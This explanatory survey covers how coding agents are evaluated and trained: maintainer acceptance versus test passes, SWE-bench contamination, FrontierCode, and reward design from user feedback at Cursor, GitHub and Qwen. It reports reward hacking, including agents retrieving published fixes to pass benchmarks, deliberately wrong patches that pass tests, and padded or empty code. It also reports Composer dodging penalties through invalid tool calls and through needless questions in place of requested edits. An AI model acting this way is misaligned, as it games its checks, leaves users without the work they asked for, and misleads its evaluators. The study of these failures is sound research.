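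METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept its patches on 30%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 44%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 16. Across the five models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 35 points to 24. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

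Maintainers rejected some patches over style or project conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem, so the test result was a false pass. The agents could not revise their work after a review, which human contributors usually do, and the maintainers reviewed without the project's usual automated checks. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

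METR found weak signs that the gap was widening, because acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field at release. The study covers agents only up to late 2025, so its 24-point gap may not describe current ones.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that many tests are unfair, because a patch can be wrong even where the tests are unfair, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that its model kept failing.

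### Why two standard benchmarks lost their value

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, shortly before METR's study appeared. Besides the flawed tests, OpenAI had found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks, which means the models had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

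OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%.

This estimate is hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 80.3%. Broken tasks with tests that are too easy make up only 4% to 9% of the benchmark. If the other broken tasks were impossible to pass fairly, a model could fairly score at most about 77%. Models may sometimes guess a requirement that the description leaves out, but they may also remember it from training or find it online.

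In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's team at Cursor had a model review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix, usually from the public web. When the team removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

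Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks by retrieving the fix (63% of 87.1%), but its score dropped by only 14 points when it couldn't do so. It could evidently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks on its own. Qwen, too, may have been able to solve many of the tasks behind its flagged passes.

Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a correction that removes later project history, so some of these shortcuts are no longer available. Agents also took them more often when the team's prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Programmers normally look up published fixes, but doing so is a problem here because the score is supposed to measure whether a model can work out a fix, and most bugs that a company needs to fix have no published answer.

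The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro have since repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and released a second version. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 try to produce wrong patches that pass the tests on 100 of its tasks, and it succeeded on 23. Models produce such patches much less often when nobody asks them to. Of 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Rajan describes this result as a lower bound, since a patch counted only if it behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed that it was wrong. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on DeepSWE. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but their results differ so much that the share of genuine passes remains uncertain even on current benchmarks.

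### Grading whether a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode is meant to measure directly what METR's maintainers judged. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, built by Cognition, the company behind Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and decided what a patch must do before they would merge it. A patch that fails any of these requirements scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria it meets, including less important ones such as readability.

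Several of the checks address weaknesses of ordinary test rewards. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. A test that runs the shipping function without checking the fee would pass on the faulty code, so it would not satisfy this check. Another check limits which files a patch may change and by how much. To reduce false failures, a language model can adapt the reference tests to the names the agent chose, which would solve the `FREE_LIMIT` problem.

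The first FrontierCode results, in June 2026, were much lower than those on older benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, which still grades whether a maintainer would merge the change.

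Maintainers' standards are partly a matter of taste. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. One FrontierCode task was to add a function that prints warnings. Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the maintainer had made it an essential requirement to use the function consistently, because someone might later change where warnings go. The objection is reasonable, though another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a correction later.

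Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check its accuracy. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but they apply that figure to false passes in one place and to all grading errors in another.

Criteria like these could also serve as a training reward, but training could then teach models to exploit them. The Qwen Team saw this when it trained a model to build web pages and had another model grade the source code and screenshots. The pages' code kept getting longer, because length raised the score without making the pages better. A grader that operated each page in a browser avoided the problem, and the model trained with it scored higher on held-out tasks.

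## What happens when models are trained on user acceptance, review and edits that last?

Besides test results, which are available as soon as a coding agent finishes a task, some companies train models on what developers do next, such as accepting a change, complaining about it or undoing it. Of the rewards in use, these come closest to churn and review. An edit counts in the model's favour if the developer accepts and keeps it, and against the model if the developer soon reverts it, which also adds to short-term churn. Deciding whether to accept an edit is a quick form of code review. But companies collect most of these responses within minutes or hours, and many defects take months to appear.

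### Rewards for accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

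0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%. The real reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. GitHub has published similar figures for the Copilot model that suggests a developer's next edit. The last column shows the first two changes multiplied together.

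| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In the last three releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter, mainly because developers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but they don't show that the accepted code was better.

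GitHub originally optimised Copilot's code completions for acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began counting how many accepted characters developers keep. Length can also be a misleading measure of quality. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

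*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a newer model that Microsoft trained with a language model as the grader. Microsoft used retention only to compare versions. It counted the accepted characters that developers had not reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Longer suggestions can raise this count even if developers keep the same share of each one. Developers' responses also depend on the editor, since preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22.4% with the model unchanged. Training on dismissals would therefore partly reward a model for how the editor displays its suggestions.

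### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
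4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of benchmarks to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and the loop starts again.

The whole loop takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when users are responding to the same version of the model that the algorithm is adjusting. Responses to older versions make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The loop's main attraction is that Cursor doesn't have to simulate users, who are much harder to simulate than the computer on which an agent runs its commands.

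Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users. The share of agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the underlying rates, the uncertainty, or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. For example, if 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, about 82% would have persisted afterwards.

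These gains are small and are weak evidence of better code. Faster responses could account for some of the drop in complaints. Cursor also hasn't published the reward formula. If it includes persistence, the first result mainly shows that training raised the number it was designed to raise.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those attempts. Discarded examples earned no positive reward either, but each update made other failed attempts less likely without penalizing invalid calls, so the share of invalid calls could grow. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

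The second loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it was not penalized for code it didn't write, and it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. For example, if an edit the user keeps earns 1, a reverted edit −1 and a question 0, a model with a 30% chance of getting the edit right averages −0.4 by editing, so it does better to ask. The Tab reward has the same structure, but Tab should stay silent when a suggestion is doubtful. Composer users have asked for the work, and although a question helps when the request is unclear, the reward didn't limit how often the model asked. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

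Models avoid risk in this way under other rewards too. In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), a model rewarded for code without security problems wrote empty programs or only comments, so the final method also rewards working code.

### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including any flaw in how Cursor collects or interprets user responses. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if they can't. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and that each attempt to cheat reveals a flaw in the training system, like a bug report.

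The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both loopholes it did not. Needless questions may well have annoyed users, but the reward still favoured asking them. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, then corrected the reward by hand.

Users are good at catching failures they can see, such as code that crashes or an edit they didn't ask for. They are much less likely to catch a defect that appears later, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Suppose it writes the shipping function from the section on coverage with `>` instead of `>=`. The user tries orders of 20 and 80, sees the right fees and moves on. An order of exactly 50 would get the wrong fee, but there may not be one for weeks. Meanwhile, the edit persists, so training makes the model more likely to write similar code.

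Training models on user acceptance, review and whether edits last can favour worse code. In the invented example below, a model can write either short edits or careful ones. The careful edits include checks for unusual inputs, and some users consider these checks unnecessary.

| Of 100 edits | Short edits | Careful edits |
|---|---|---|
| User rejects or reverts the edit within an hour | 10 | 14 |
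| User keeps the edit, and a defect appears months later | 12 | 3 |
| User keeps the edit, and it has no defect | 78 | 83 |

A reward for edits that last an hour favours short edits over careful ones, 90 to 86, although the careful ones are more often correct. No user would report errors in time to change this. Nobody has published data on how often this happens in practice. The same problem would apply to security holes and code that is hard to maintain.

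Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Users should then notice features that don't work together, but they won't find the shipping bug unless someone tries an order of 50. Waiting longer to see whether an edit persists would help only partly. As the survival studies of agent code showed, most later changes to a line don't fix a defect, and an untouched line can still be wrong.

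### Learning from what developers write back

The Qwen Team trained a model on recorded conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its own company. *The Verification Horizon* reports 125,528 of these conversations, divided into 535,737 rounds, each with one user message and the assistant's full response. A language model labelled each response positive, negative or neutral based on the user's next message. If the user wrote "no, revert it" or reworded the same request, the label was negative. The labelling model had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral in unclear cases.

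After the opening rounds, in which users describe the task, 20.0% of rounds were labeled negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. Developers seem to complain when something goes wrong and otherwise move on to the next request. More than half of the negative labels were for mistakes in carrying out the task, and about a fifth were for misunderstandings. A neutral label doesn't mean the code was right, because a developer who missed a bug would probably also move on to the next request.

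The team compared three ways of training on these records:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate all the responses equally and ignores the labels.
- Reweighted fine-tuning gives positive responses a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and negative ones 0.8.
- Span-KTO trains the model to imitate neutral responses, but makes positive ones more likely and negative ones less likely.

For each positive or negative response S, Span-KTO computes

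r = log π(S) − log π₀(S),

where π(S) is the probability that the model now gives the response and π₀(S) is the probability before training. It then pushes r above a running average for positive responses and below it for negative ones. Reweighting can't do this, because even with a low weight the model still learns to imitate the bad response.

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On the company's private Aone-bench, it solved 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 59.8%, compared with 54.2%, while reweighting gained only one point. Discarding the negative responses by setting their weight to zero lowered the average on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because a response that ends in a mistake often contains many useful steps.

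This is better evidence than Cursor's, because success on SWE-bench depends on tests rather than on the user reactions used for training. Complaints about visible mistakes did teach the model something that carried over to other tasks. However, the 13.3 points measure the gain from using the labels rather than ignoring them, not the model's improvement over its state before training. The team also compared the best saved version from each method, which may overstate the results. None of the benchmarks measured whether the code later developed defects.

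### Merged pull requests as training material

Merged pull requests record changes that somebody has approved, and the simplest way to use them is to train a model to imitate them. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16.4 million pull requests and kept 18.59% after removing those that came from bots, had never merged or changed no real source code. They trained a model on about two million of these, then on examples of finding the right code and fixing it. The model solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than a standard model of the same family, though the second stage of training may account for part of the gain.

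Merged code doesn't show the intermediate edits developers made. GitHub first trained its edit-suggestion model on internal pull requests, and the model rarely changed unfinished code and often suggested nothing. The data contained no half-finished edits or abandoned attempts, and almost no examples in which the right choice was to leave the code alone. GitHub got better results by training on a smaller set of recorded editing sessions.

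A merged patch can also serve as the reference answer for RL. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave a model a bug report and the relevant files, then compared its patch with the one developers had merged. A patch in the wrong format scored −1. Any other patch scored between 0 and 1, based on how closely its text matched the merged patch. This scoring requires no tests, so it works for projects that are hard to run.

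The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model of its size. Given the right files and one attempt, it fixed 34.8% of the bugs, compared with 29.6% for a version trained by imitation. Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model almost never produced one, so the average reward stayed near zero.

Similar text doesn't always mean similar behaviour. Suppose the merged fix to the shipping function is `if total >= 50:`. Wei and colleagues used a standard Python text comparison, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length. Applied to this line alone, it gives:

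| Model's line | Similarity | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `if total > 49:` | 0.83 | No, an order of 49.50 ships free |
| `if not total < 50:` | 0.79 | Yes |

A reward for text similarity to the original developers' fix can score a wrong fix above a correct one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity reward may discourage solutions that work equally well but look different. Such a reward was good enough to improve a weak model in 2025, but it would hold back a model that can find better fixes than the original developers did.

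Trainers could instead reward a model when people merge its pull requests and penalise it when they reject them, but rejections often have nothing to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed, and examined 717 of them by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected because of the project's workflow, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

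Acceptance is a noisy signal too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of a merge more than including tests did. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality.

### Rewards for writing reviews

Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, tried two rewards for training models to write review comments. The first measures whether a comment means the same as the human reviewer's. For the second, another model edits the code based on the comment, and the reward measures how close the result is to the developer's actual revision. This discourages vague comments such as "not well-written", because they don't specify what to change.

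*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for writing reviews that cover a checklist. A language model writes its own version of a merged pull request, and the differences between this version and the merged code become the checklist. The reward rises with each item the review mentions. Because a review could cover more items just by being longer, the reward falls once it is much longer than the reference. Without that penalty, training could produce reviews that mention everything and make the one serious bug hard to find.

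The trained models covered up to 40% more of the checklist than strong general models. But the benchmark uses the same kind of checklist as the reward, and some differences from the merged code may be matters of taste. Neither reward measures how many defects reach users after a review. As with discussion length in human reviews, a higher score could mean that the model comments more without preventing more bugs.

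### Has anyone trained a model on churn or predicted defects?

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the size of its own edits. Their measure, which is close to relative churn, is the number of lines the model inserts, deletes or replaces, divided by the length of the faulty program. When they rewarded the models only for correct repairs, the models fixed more bugs but rewrote more and more of the code, until this ratio exceeded 0.6.

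They then added a penalty for large edits. It applies only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the model's attempts at the same task succeed, so the model can't gain by making a tiny edit that fixes nothing. The reward for a correct repair is

1 − β × σ((edit size − average) ÷ standard deviation),

where the average and standard deviation come from the correct attempts, β sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With β = 0.4, a repair of average size earns 0.80, one that is a standard deviation smaller earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation larger earns 0.71.

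The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. A minimal repair is a correct one that changes no more than the reference fix does.

| Training | Python, correct | Python, minimal | Verilog, correct | Verilog, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

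The penalty made the edits far smaller without reducing the number of correct repairs, so a churn measure can be a useful second reward when tests check the result. But the tasks were short programs with deliberately inserted bugs, so the study can't show whether smaller edits lead to fewer defects in a real project. Similarly, *BoostAPR* (2026) subtracts a penalty for large edits from a reward based on tests, and *CROCODIL* (2026) compares the size of the model's edit with the developer's. Both methods also need tests to check the result, because either penalty alone would favour changing nothing.

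The size of an edit differs from later churn, which measures how much of the code developers rewrite afterwards. No published model appears to have been trained directly on churn in the weeks after a merge or on a defect predictor's score. Masud and colleagues describe rewards based mainly on running the code, comparing it with a reference or asking another model to judge it. None of the work above rewards a low number of review cycles either. Such a reward would be risky because a single cycle can mean clean work or a careless reviewer. Companies may have tried these rewards without publishing the results.

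The reward closest to a defect predictor's score comes from a static checker, which looks for likely faults without running the code. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), the DiffuCoder model solved 67.1% of one set of short problems after training with this reward, compared with 53.9% after training on test results. On two other sets, the gain was less than one percentage point. The checker uses only the current code, not the change history that makes process metrics useful.

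Training on actual defects would be difficult mainly because they take so long to appear. If Cursor waited six months to see which edits caused bugs, it could have released more than 800 newer versions by then, and the labels would be for a model nobody uses any more. Some bugs take years to find, so many labels would still be wrong, and training would reward buggy edits as clean.

It would also be hard to trace each bug to the edit that caused it. By the time someone fixes the bug, other people and agents may have changed the same file, and SZZ often flags the wrong commit. Common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, but a project merges only one. If a model made eight attempts, seven would never reach users, so nobody would learn which of those seven contained a defect.

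A defect predictor could score all eight attempts at once. But most predictors rely partly on commit size, so a model could lower its predicted risk by splitting its changes into smaller commits. Defects found late may be more useful for checking a reward than as the reward itself. A company could give randomly chosen teams a model trained on user feedback, give other teams the same model without that training, and count the bugs in each group's code a year later.
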